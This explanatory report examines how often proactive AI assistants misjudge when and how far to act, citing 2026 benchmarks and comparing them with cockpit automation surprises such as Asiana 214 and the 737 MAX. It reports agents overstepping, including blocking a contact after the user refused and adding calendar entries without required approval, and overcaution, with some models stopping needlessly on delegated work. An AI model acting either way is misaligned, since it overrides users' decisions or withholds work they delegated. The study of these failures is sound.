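Suppose the assistant takes 200 actions and gets 90% of them right. The illustrator notices 8 of the 20 errors, so the record shows 96% accuracy. If they come to trust the assistant and notice only 2 of the 20 errors in its next 200 actions, the record shows 99%. The assistant has not improved, but its record now gives it good reason to ask less often. A record of this kind can't be used to measure how often today's assistants are actually wrong.

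Recommenders also get far more chances to learn from each person than assistants do. The median Kuaishou user supplied thousands of responses, while the illustrator may send forty invoices a year and do one favour. A single unnoticed error could therefore affect the assistant's inferences much more than a recommender's.

Developers could have the assistant label an action "unknown", rather than wanted or unwanted, until the user has opened it and responded. The assistant would then learn from far fewer cases, mostly ones where the user was already paying attention.

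## How often today's proactive assistants misjudge when and how far to act

An assistant's own record leaves out the mistakes that nobody noticed. To find out how often an assistant is wrong, researchers need someone else to judge every response, and in 2026 several groups built tests to do this. Nearly all of these tests use invented people and simulated apps.

### How HALO works

Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, collected human verdicts on 8,000 responses from ten models. Their 400 scenarios follow 50 invented people, each with email, a calendar, chat, contacts and a wallet, plus a small database and some text files. Every scenario develops one need over four to six events. The need may be something missing for a future plan, an activity that has stalled, a possible loss or an optional benefit. A test runs like this:

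1. The agent reads a description of the person and the events so far. Nobody has asked it for help.
2. It searches the apps, database and files as often as it likes.
3. It gives a single command, such as a reminder, a draft or a payment, or it does nothing.
4. A human annotator decides whether the response was acceptable, meaning useful, supported by the evidence, and right in timing and scope. Doing nothing is acceptable if the agent had good reason to wait.
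5. If the annotator rejects a command, they record whether it came too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much.

Each scenario has a moment when help would be too early and a later one when it would be too late. The agent also needs a fact from the database or files to respond well. For example, a trip in the calendar might justify a reminder about supplies, but only a file would show whether the agent may buy them.

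### Too early and too far

The table gives results for eight of the ten models, as percentages of each model's 800 responses. A response can be both too early and excessive.

| Model | Acceptable | Did nothing | Executed an action | Too early | Went too far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 30 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70 | 32 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 65 | 4 | 18 | 21 | 15 |
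| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 3 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 4 | 30 | 28 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55 | 0.4 | 27 | 25 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 3 | 7 | 26 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30 | 5 | 13 | 28 | 17 |

The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.88% of the time. Annotators rejected 3,575 responses across all models, and 61.20% of those came too early, went too far, or both. Responses with these two faults made up about 27% of all responses.

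Many of these errors would have been minor, since a premature alert takes only a moment of the person's attention. Across all ten models, 69% of responses only alerted the person, and 4% prepared something. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely went beyond an alert, but 26% of its responses came too early, so most of its premature responses must have been alerts.

The models executed an action outright in 16.09% of cases, or about 1,290 times, for example by sending a message, paying someone or changing a calendar event. Annotators rejected 312 of these executions even though the timing was right, usually because the action went too far. They also rejected executions for bad timing, so they accepted at most 76%. In the invented invoice example, acting was better than waiting only if the assistant was at least 85% sure, even with an illustrator who noticed nine in ten mistakes.

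In one family scenario, a stored authorisation allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive. Most people who didn't know about the restriction would see those additions as helpful.

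### Why a model that always helps scores badly

Qwen3.8-27B did nothing in only three of its 800 cases. Annotators never faulted it for staying silent when it should have helped, but they accepted just 55.13% of its responses. A model that always responds is wrong whenever it should have waited, and HALO has many such cases. Annotators accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's silence in 23% of cases and judged its response premature in another 10.5%, so waiting was probably right about a third of the time.

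Pei and colleagues also compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with the older Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same 623 moments. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened more often, by 29 percentage points. It gained 6 points from extra acceptable help but lost 21 points of acceptable silence, so it scored 15 points lower overall. Intervening more can also raise the score. Qwen3.8-27B intervened much more than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B and scored 14 points higher at the moments both models faced, mainly because the smaller model often did too little.

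Gemini 3.8 Flash ran nearly as many commands before an acceptable intervention (about 15 on average) as before an acceptable silence (about 17). Annotators accepted 59% of alerts when the model had read something in the database or files, and 41% when it hadn't. After allowing for differences between models and situations, the gap is about 9 points.

### How far HALO's figures carry over

These percentages don't show how often an assistant would be wrong in someone's home or office, because the researchers chose how many moments called for waiting, and real life probably has many more of them. Each moment in HALO also starts afresh, whereas an always-on assistant has to keep holding back day after day, with a new chance to act too soon each time.

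Each response got one verdict from one of 20 annotators, who had broadly similar backgrounds and had to imagine what the invented person would want. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline response could please one user and annoy another.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol invented the people and wrote the scenarios. Human reviewers checked every scenario and sent 111 of the 400 back for revision. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family as Sol, came eighth of the ten models, even though a model might do better on scenarios written by a related model.

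HALO's agents couldn't ask a question and wait for the answer, whereas products such as Dots and Muse ask before many outward actions. HALO is harsher in that respect, so it is better evidence of what models would do if a user let them act freely. It is also more lenient than those products because its records always contained the deciding fact. Assistants would make additional mistakes when that fact was never written down, as with the illustrator's agreement to draw the March cover for free.

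The ten models also don't include the strongest ones available in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so much better than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro that further improvement seems likely.

### Clear instructions, vague ones and none

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents control of an emulated Android phone with 23 apps. The agents see only a log of the user's past behaviour, such as what the person ordered for lunch and when, with irrelevant entries mixed in. Another language model plays the user, based on a profile hidden from the agents, and answers any questions they ask.

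The instructions are clear in 42 tasks and vague in another 86, such as "order lunch for me today". The remaining 64 contain no request, and the agent decides from the log, the time and the place whether to act, ask or stay silent. Each of these situations comes up for a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother, because the right response to the same event can be to help one person and stay silent with another.

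These are the success rates for four of the 11 models, with easy and hard tasks combined:

| Model | Clear instructions | Vague request | No request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 44% | 69% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 79% | 30% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79% | 28% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 48% | 14% | 63% |

All four models did far worse when they had to work out what the user wanted. Two thirds of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on vague requests came from asking too little before acting.

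Scores in the last column are higher partly because staying silent is sometimes correct. Qwen3.5-9B completed fewer than 5% of the vague requests but succeeded in 66% of the tasks with no request. The larger Qwen3.5-397B stayed silent in 74% of the cases where it should have, but acted in only 32% of the cases that called for action.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, failed 20 of the 64 tasks in which the user made no request. In 12, it stepped in when it shouldn't have, and in four it missed a chance to help. In three it had trouble operating the phone, and in one it carried on after the user had refused.

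KnowU-Bench dates from April 2026, and most of the models it tested are older than those in HALO. Current models would probably do better, though HALO found the same tendency to do too much.

### An unwanted shopping session and a blocked contact

Chen, Lu and colleagues describe a failed run in which nothing in the user's situation called for help, but the agent decided that the user needed to shop. Without asking, it opened the shopping app Taodian from the home screen, went into the store and then into the user's personal account page. The researchers don't describe any purchase, so the harm may have been small.

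In the other, more worrying case, the developer received a text reading "Hi, this is Bob, my new number". The developer's profile included no habit of saving new contacts, so the agent had no reason to do anything. It asked whether to act, and the user said no. The agent then decided the message was spam and blocked the number.

In another KnowU-Bench task, blocking a suspicious sender was correct. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent overgeneralised from cases like that and also misread the user's answer. If Bob were a real colleague, his messages would stop arriving, and the developer might not wonder why for weeks.

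This failure matters for the consent view because the safeguard had worked until then. The agent asked, and the user read the question and clearly refused. A system that enforced the refusal outside the model, as Tang and colleagues' ledger of permissions would, could have stopped the agent from blocking the number. Even the best model stopped after a refusal only 83% of the time, although that figure probably comes from few refusals.

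### Newer models looking for work

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from November, tested 17 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, as assistants in a simulated company. The assistant reads an employee's email, chat, calendar and files, lists what the employee still has to do, and then does it. The 120 genuine tasks are mixed with requests that someone has already answered and requests meant for colleagues.

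Over three runs per model, the assistants listed 1,663 tasks that the employee didn't have to do. About 60% were requests that someone had answered on an earlier day, and the workspace showed that they were closed. Another 28% belonged to a colleague, and the rest came from background material that contained no request. About one in ten of the tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 listed as open was a false alarm, compared with four in ten for Grok 4.7.

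The researchers had the assistants carry out only the genuine tasks, so the study did not measure how much damage acting on the false alarms would have done. The assistants earned full credit about half the time. In 10% of attempts, they acted on the wrong record, contacted the wrong people or used the wrong channel.

Some models instead stopped too often. GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% of the genuine tasks but stopped to ask a question, or reported that it was blocked, in 41% of its attempts, compared with 7% for Claude Opus 5.5. These stops count as failures in the test because the assistant already had permission and usually had enough information, but a user might well prefer a needless question to a document sent to the wrong client.

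*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) found even more hesitation. Its simulator, Proactivity-Gym, runs agents through ten scenarios lasting seven to ten days each, with users who differ in how much they delegate. When a user had completely delegated an action, the agents made no valid attempt at it in 77% of cases. For Claude Opus 5, the most capable model tested, the figure was 46%. Weak ability may explain some of this, since the researchers included very small models and switched off extended reasoning in the main tests.

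Video assistants, which watch a live scene and decide when to speak, also err in both directions. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) reports that they tend to respond too early, while models trained to take initiative can become too quiet. If developers lower an assistant's initiative for every kind of action, it will probably take fewer unwanted actions but miss more wanted ones. The assistant has to tell which actions its user has delegated, but in Proactivity-Gym even the best combination of model and software chose the level of initiative the user wanted in only 54% of tasks.

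### What overstepping does to trust

Oh and colleagues also studied how people react when an assistant does good work but oversteps. They recruited 30 students and professionals who knew language models well and had them read four logs, each covering a week of an assistant's work. The assistant's results were correct in every log. In some logs it always took as much initiative as the user had said they wanted, and in others it sometimes or always took too much or too little.

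In one log, someone taking a language class tells the assistant to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. On day 2 the assistant proposes a session, waits for approval and then adds it. On day 4 it adds another session, which is useful and fits a free slot, but it doesn't ask first and only reports the change afterwards.

Participants rated their trust in the assistant on days 2, 4 and 7, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the assistant went from respecting the user's preference to ignoring it, but rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting the preference. In the log where the assistant ignored the preference once and then respected it again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the assistant's last action as highly appropriate (4.71).

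Too little initiative also annoyed people. One participant stopped trusting an assistant that kept asking for approval after the user had told it not to. But participants objected more to an assistant acting without required approval than to one asking needlessly. In 68% of comparisons where the user had required approval, they chose an assistant that asked first but left out some details over one that did complete work without asking. When the user had delegated the action, they chose an assistant that went ahead but left out some details in only 15% of comparisons, and otherwise preferred one that asked needlessly but did complete work.

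These results support Vogel's point that a harmless email can still damage trust. They don't show whether people object to unrequested action itself, because the assistant on day 4 broke an explicit instruction. Stanton complained about an email she hadn't asked for, and people may react less strongly when they have never stated a preference. The participants also read every action in a log, while a real user would lose trust only if they noticed the extra session.

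Automated judges largely missed errors in how much initiative an assistant took. Two language models rated Claude Opus 5 about 4.25 out of 5 for trustworthiness, although it chose the wrong level in nearly half of its tasks. Developers who rely on such judges could easily release an assistant that does good work but keeps overstepping.

The study's results also suggest when an assistant should offer help. Participants accepted correct help that competed with what the user was doing in only 27% of their answers, but they accepted help prepared overnight in 98%, even if it needed correcting in the morning. An assistant could, for example, draft an invoice overnight for the user to review the next day.

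### What real users turn down

Simulated users can be easier to please than real ones. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a language model playing the user accepted 72% of the proposals from Claude, the best-received assistant, and rejected 8%. For the rest, it looked for more information before deciding, which the researchers take as a sign that those proposals came too early.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional programmers through five days of normal work. An assistant in their code editor made 229 unrequested offers to improve their code. The programmers opened 52% of the offers made just after they had saved a finished piece of work to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of the offers of more help made just after they had turned down an AI edit. One said these offers felt "like advertisement".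 In a survey afterwards, only 27% of participants rated the suggestions reliable.

Users often neither accept nor refuse an assistant's proposal. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines real chatbot conversations and identifies 395 cases in which the assistant proposed how it would proceed. Users explicitly agreed in 7% of cases. In 41% they carried on with the activity without saying yes, and in 24% they neither acknowledged the proposal nor built on it. In most of the remaining quarter, they revised or rejected it. An assistant that treated everything short of an objection as consent would record approval for about three quarters of its proposals, although users clearly agreed, even in part, to only about one in eleven.

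Both studies concern offers and proposals. Neither measures how often users reverse something an assistant has already done, which would be the most direct evidence about the execute level. OpenAI and Meta could estimate that rate from their assistants' activity records.

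## What pilots miss when cockpit automation acts on its own

Airline pilots have supervised automatic systems for decades, and researchers have used simulators to study what pilots notice. A cockpit system usually does what the crew set it up to do, but problems start when it changes its behaviour by itself and the crew doesn't realise.

An autopilot has modes, which are settings that determine how it behaves and what its controls do. For example, it climbs at a fixed rate in one mode and at whatever rate keeps the airspeed steady in another. Pilots select many modes, but an autopilot can also change mode without a command, because the aircraft has reached a certain height or because of how the system interprets something a pilot did. Abbreviations on a screen in front of each pilot show the current modes.

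Assistants can have modes in the same sense. When the illustrator taps "approve", the assistant might send one invoice or let every later invoice to the same client go out unseen, depending on a setting the illustrator changed months ago.

### A climb that didn't stop

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) works through a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators. The case was one of five in which an aircraft strayed from its assigned altitude.

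On the MD-88 airliner, one setting controls how the aircraft climbs, and pilots can also "arm" a stop at a chosen altitude. As the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to a mode that levels off smoothly, and it disarms the stop because the new mode now handles levelling off. In one case, air traffic control had told the crew to climb from 2,100 feet to 5,000 feet and stay there.

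| When | What the captain did | What the autopilot did | What the crew could see or hear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At 2,100 feet | Set 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute | Armed the stop and began to climb | "ALT" in the window for armed settings |
| At 4,000 feet | Pressed a button to climb at a steady airspeed instead | Changed how it climbed and kept the stop armed | "ALT" still in the window |
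| 3 seconds later | Nothing | Switched to levelling off and disarmed the stop | "ALT CAP" as the new mode, and the armed window went blank |
| 0.1 seconds later | Turned a wheel to climb at about 4,000 feet a minute | Abandoned the levelling-off and climbed at the new rate | The armed window stayed blank |
| At 5,000 feet | Said "Oops, it didn't arm" and pressed the button to hold altitude | Levelled off at about 5,500 feet | A voice repeating "altitude" |

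The captain got the cause wrong. The stop had armed, but it disarmed itself when the aircraft began to level off, and he then cancelled the levelling-off by turning the wheel. The same turn a few seconds earlier would have changed only the rate of climb.

Nobody could have reacted to a change that appeared a tenth of a second before. But even at the new rate, the aircraft still needed about 13 seconds to reach 5,000 feet, and during that time the only sign that it would no longer stop there was an empty window where "ALT" had been. The captain had little reason to look at that window, because he had set the altitude himself and a pilot would naturally expect the setting to hold until the aircraft arrived.

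Rushby wanted to find such traps before pilots encountered them in flight. He described the autopilot as a small set of states, with four climb modes and a stop that is either armed or not. He then added what a pilot would plausibly believe, that an armed stop stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. That gives at most 16 combinations, so a computer can try every sequence of events and report any that makes the belief false. In one such sequence, the pilot arms the stop, the aircraft gets close to the altitude, and the pilot picks another climb mode. Rushby built the example to explain the method and doesn't guarantee that it accurately describes the real autopilot.

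An assistant's permissions and approval settings are simple enough to check this way, although no one could list every guess a language model might make. A developer could write down a belief such as "nothing reaches a client until I approve it", then search for any sequence of settings changes that makes it false.

### Why automation surprises people

An automation surprise is an event in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, combined their own simulator studies, surveys and conversations with pilots with incident reports and other people's research. They found that surprises are most likely when three things come together:

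- The system acts on its own, without an instruction immediately beforehand.
- The operator's understanding of how it works has gaps.
- The system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

All three were present in the simulated climb. A proactive assistant acts on its own by definition, so its developers can reduce surprises only by improving what users understand and see.

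Pilots told the researchers they found themselves asking "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" One complained that changes can creep in "unless you stare at it". According to Woods and Sarter, crews generally discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behavior rather than from the displays that show what the automation is doing. For example, the aircraft may fly past the point where it should have started its descent. By then, the crew may have too little time to recover.

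For the illustrator, the equivalent of odd aircraft behaviour is a puzzled reply from the editor, if the editor writes at all.

Woods and Sarter distinguish between making information available and making it easy to take in and use, which they call observability. They judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they weren't looking for. The illustrator wouldn't be looking for an invoice that nobody requested, so an entry in a record that the illustrator has to open would fail this test.

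They also warn about automation that compensates for a growing problem without alerting the crew. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, an autopilot can keep correcting for the imbalance until it can correct no further. The crew then takes over an aircraft that is already hard to control. A human co-pilot would have mentioned that the controls were getting heavy. An assistant might do something similar by offering an illustrator's unhappy client one small discount after another, so that the illustrator hears of the problem only when the client leaves.

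Adding alerts is not a simple fix, because a sound for every automated action would give pilots too much information, and a warning at a fixed threshold often comes too early or too late. Woods and Sarter want feedback that builds up gradually as the system gets into difficulty, highlights changes, and shows what should happen next. They cite the moving map as a success because it lets pilots see at a glance where the aircraft is heading.

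Woods and Sarter's evidence is stronger on how surprises happen than on how often they happen. Simulator studies reveal many problems, but researchers often design the flights to be difficult. Woods and Sarter say the same breakdowns occur occasionally in ordinary flying and mostly do no harm, and only a few have contributed to accidents.

### What pilots look at

AeroSafety World (2008) reports Boeing research showing that pilots miss 30–40% of mode changes, even though the main flight display briefly draws a green box around each new mode.

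An eye-tracking experiment helps explain what pilots miss when automation acts on its own. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the experiment, which Boeing ran with NASA and with Sarter and Wickens at the University of Illinois. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and afterwards tested how well they understood the automation.

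Several events on the flight, such as a late runway change or an instruction that took the aircraft off its programmed route, required the pilots to keep track of modes. At three points, the researchers also changed the mode display artificially to see whether the pilots would notice.

The pilots watched basic flight information much more than the mode display. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the system made by itself. In other cases they read the display but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft's path. The researchers attributed this partly to displays that were hard to interpret and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding.

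The last finding matters for any assistant that relies on notifications. The illustrator could read a message such as "Invoice 114 sent to client" and still not connect it with the cover they drew for free.

Eye-tracking is limited evidence of what pilots are aware of. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can look at something without taking it in, and can know about something they haven't looked at directly. Jarvis (2017) adds in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* that most earlier research followed one pilot at a time, usually the one flying. Jarvis tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews and suggests that some apparently poor monitoring comes from both pilots monitoring in parallel.

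If so, a second pilot adds less protection than it might seem to. If two pilots each missed 35% of mode changes and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only about 12% of the changes, and three pilots would all miss about 4%. But pilots who look at the same things and share the same beliefs will tend to miss the same changes.

### How often surprises happen in ordinary flying

Simulators can't show how often automation surprises pilots on a normal working day. *Automation surprise* (de Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who reported about three surprises a year each. The consequences were rarely serious. Fewer than 10% of the cases put the aircraft into an undesired state, or less than one such case per pilot every three years.

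These figures suggest that trained crews catch most surprises in time or that most surprises are harmless. But pilots can report only the surprises they noticed and remember. If the autopilot changed mode and changed back while nobody was looking, no pilot would report it, and pilots may forget trivial surprises.

Researchers also disagree about why automation surprises happen. De Boer and Dekker, in *Models of Automation Surprise*, describe two fundamentally different approaches in the literature, based on different ideas about how people think and work with automation. If the main cause is that operators don't look, training and reminders might help, but if ordinary attention can't keep up with the system's complexity, designers have to simplify the system.

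### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The weather was clear and the crew could see the runway. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, and the investigators' later accounts describe what happened:

1. The aircraft was too high on its approach. The captain flying it, who was new to the 777, chose an autopilot mode that he thought would bring it down faster.
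2. He had apparently forgotten that less than a minute earlier he had set an altitude of 3,000 feet, in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The autopilot began climbing towards it.
3. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. The autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, went into a mode called HOLD. In this mode it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and doesn't control speed.
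5. The word "HOLD" appeared in green on the display in front of each pilot. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.
6. The engines stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 knots to 109. The crew wanted 137.
7. The other captain, an instructor who was monitoring the approach, added power at about 90 feet, too late to climb away.

The change to HOLD depended on an assumption about what the pilot wanted. Roger Cox, one of the investigators, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing designed HOLD so that pilots could adjust the power without first disconnecting the autothrottle. When a pilot moves the levers, the autothrottle hands over control. It is usually reasonable to assume that the pilot wants this, but this pilot believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed.

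The pilot was also relying on a safety feature that lets the autothrottle "wake up" and add power by itself if the aircraft gets too slow. Instructors had demonstrated it in the simulator, and he told investigators he was "astonished" by it, according to Informa Markets. But the feature doesn't work in HOLD mode. It would have worked if the autothrottle had been fully disconnected instead.

Cox found that many other 777 pilots didn't know about this exception. Boeing's manual was unclear about it, Asiana's training slides left it out, and the simulator demonstration showed the feature only when it worked. One instructor had run into the exception and taught it to his students, including this captain, but his warning never reached the company's manuals. According to FlightGlobal, even a test pilot for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, told investigators that he hadn't understood the feature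 on the similar Boeing 787.

An assistant that catches some mistakes could mislead its user in the same way. After two warnings about duplicate invoices, the illustrator may assume that the assistant checks every invoice for duplicates, when it might check only the ones it drafts from a template.

*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports a talk by Cox and his fellow investigator William Bramble on how the crew missed the low speed. The monitoring pilot took about 17 seconds to detect it, and the pilot flying took at least 24. They paid less attention to the speed because they thought the autothrottle was maintaining it, and they were busy with a checklist, the landing clearance and a steep descent. Bramble said that people monitor automated functions less as their manual work increases, and that practice and training do little to change this.

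The aircraft also had a low-speed alert. But the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains that designers built the alert to prevent stalls in cruise, and that it didn't account for how low an aircraft is just before landing or how long its engines take to respond.

The automation was only part of the cause. The crew were tired, the instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time, and the two captains each thought the other was responsible for abandoning the landing. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, so its pilots had little practice flying by hand. The NTSB mainly blamed the crew's errors, but listed as a contributing factor the complexity of the automation, which manuals and training described inadequately. Boeing replied that every system had performed as designed, and that crews had made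 more than 55 million safe landings with this automation, according to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*.

Boeing's figure shows that the design rarely leads to disaster, but not how often crews misunderstood HOLD, because most of those misunderstandings would have ended in a normal landing.

### When the crew's correction makes things worse

The Asiana crew noticed too late, but in other cases pilots noticed quickly and their correction didn't do what they expected. In February 1991, the crew of an Interflug Airbus A310 abandoned a landing in Moscow, and the automation put the aircraft into a climb that the captain thought was too steep. He pushed the control column forward, believing that this switched off the autopilot. The autopilot stayed on and adjusted the tail to push the nose back up. The aircraft stalled four times in about six minutes before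 the pilots recovered, and nobody was hurt.

In a similar accident at Nagoya three years later, the crew pushed the nose down while the autopilot, still set to abandon the landing, moved the tail to raise the nose. The aviation journalist Learmount writes that by the time the pilots disconnected the autopilot, their controls could no longer overcome the tail's position.

The autopilot was working towards a different goal from these pilots, and neither crew understood how to make it stop. An assistant could create the same kind of conflict over a calendar. If the illustrator deletes a meeting that the assistant added, the assistant finds the gap and adds the meeting again, because it is still working towards "follow up with every client". The illustrator can correct this only by finding and changing the goal that produces the meetings.

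### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the system behind the 737 MAX accidents, is closer to unrequested action than any autopilot mode, because no pilot asked for it or switched it on. An autopilot that levels off at 5,000 feet is carrying out an instruction, even if the pilot doesn't know all the details.

Boeing added MCAS to meet certification requirements. A wing stalls if it meets the air at too steep an angle, so when the angle-of-attack sensor indicated too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor, whereas the fighter jets' ground collision system shuts itself off if it can't verify its sensor readings.

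On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* (2019). The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. AVweb's *Lion Air* summarises them as a design that depended on a single sensor, wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, inadequate documentation, crew errors, and the maintenance staff's failure to detect that the sensor was miscalibrated.

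On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a false reading from one sensor again caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. All 157 people on board died.

Only the first crew had not been told about MCAS, although people often say that neither had. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the system was largely unknown to pilots before the Lion Air crash. In its comments on the Ethiopian report, the NTSB pointed out that Boeing then gave all 737 MAX operators information about MCAS, four months before the Ethiopian crash. Regulators required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for dealing with unwanted movement of the tail, but did not require formal training.

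Written instructions were evidently not enough for the second crew. This matters for AI assistants because developers usually explain a new behaviour in a short message when they release it, and few users will remember that message months later when something goes wrong.

The crews also faced a different problem from the one at San Francisco, because they had plenty of signs that something was wrong but had to work out what it was. A faulty sensor can set off several warnings at once, and the NTSB examined how these affected the pilots in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Aerospace America's article on the study reports that the combination of alerts did not prompt the crews to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Before the MAX entered service, Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to that combination.

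Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and respond correctly. US rules let manufacturers make such assumptions but gave no clear guidance on how to handle multiple alerts. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told reporters that there was a gap between those assumptions and what the crews experienced, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

The notice rate in the expected-cost calculations is the same kind of assumption. A developer who lets an assistant send invoices because "the user will see the notification" is relying on users to read it, understand it, and know what to do next. The developer can test this with volunteers who have agreed to such tests, by having an assistant make a harmless mistake on a normal busy day and recording how many of them correct it.

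Investigators still disagree about whether the Ethiopian crew could have saved the aircraft. In their report, Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing and called the dive "unrecoverable". The US and French authorities accepted Boeing's role but identified pilot error as a critical contributing factor, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

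Even if the NTSB is right, a crew under pressure wouldn't necessarily have found the correct response. An undo button has the same limitation, since before using it the illustrator has to realise that the editor's sudden coolness is connected to an invoice.

### Do users have it easier than pilots?

Users of AI assistants are in some ways much worse placed than pilots, who study the automation, practise in simulators and sit in front of the displays while it works. Even so, Bramble cites a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they weren't comfortable with their understanding of the automatic flight systems until they had flown with passengers for about three months. The pilots estimated that 42% of what they knew about these systems came from such flights rather than the classroom.

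Users of an assistant have to learn almost everything this way, which works poorly when feedback is weak. Mumaw lists the difficulties for pilots: the system doesn't show enough of its state, nobody is there to explain it, and its complexity can make it seem inconsistent. An autopilot follows fixed rules that a patient pilot could learn, but an assistant built on a language model can seem even less consistent, since a small difference in the wording of an email may change what it does.

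The pilot also has a clear expectation to check the aircraft's behaviour against. The captain in the simulator wanted 5,000 feet and realised something was wrong as soon as the aircraft passed it. The illustrator isn't expecting an invoice, so has no similar cue that something is wrong.

But users of AI assistants usually have far more time than pilots to correct a mistake. In the San Francisco crash, 28 seconds passed between the speed falling below its target and someone adding power. A user who finds an unwanted calendar entry the next morning can delete it. Woods and Sarter worry about surprises that people discover through their effects mainly because an aircraft may leave no time to recover, and that worry doesn't apply to many errands.

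The extra time helps less with a message, because the recipient may read it within a minute. The user then has about as little time to react as a pilot does, and isn't watching.

Users can also ask the assistant why it did something. The illustrator can type the question and get a reply in plain English, while pilots had to work out the answer from a few abbreviations. This could be an improvement on the cockpit if the reply is accurate, but it helps only after the illustrator has noticed that something happened.

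Boeing's 30–40% figure comes from professionals watching a live display, and it counts missed mode changes, most of which were presumably correct. It is therefore not an estimate of how many wrong actions an assistant's users would miss. It does show that attentive, trained people can miss information that is in front of them. Developers would need good evidence before assuming that distracted, untrained people do better.

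### Flying became safer as automation grew

Someone who favours initiative could reply that the overall record matters more than a few famous accidents. The FAA's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) makes the strongest case for automation. The joint working group included regulators, industry and researchers, among them Woods, Sarter and staff from Boeing and Airbus. The group concluded that commercial aviation was the safest transport system in the world, with its lowest accident rate ever, and that automated systems had contributed significantly to this.

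This is a good argument that automation surprises don't justify doing without automation. An illustrator who forgets to send five invoices a year might reasonably accept an assistant that sends one by mistake.

The working group credited automation along with better pilot training, professional skill, improved procedures for crews and air traffic control, and better collection of safety data. It found that pilots frequently deal with risks and that the aviation system depends on their doing so. The safety record therefore reflects automation with skilled people watching it, and it can't show how safe the same automation would be if nobody were paying attention.

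The evidence about pilots may also be biased in the other direction. The group noted that most safety data describe things that went wrong, and that few sources record crews handling a difficult situation well. Studies of surprises can therefore make oversight look worse than it is.

The group found that mode errors continued even after years of improvements in design and training, and that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene. For the near term, it recommended better training and procedures. In the longer term, it wanted manufacturers to reduce the number and complexity of modes and to give pilots better feedback when a mode changes. The United States had already completed new standards for flight guidance systems in 2006, according to AeroSafety World, but new designs replace old ones slowly because aircraft stay in service for decades.

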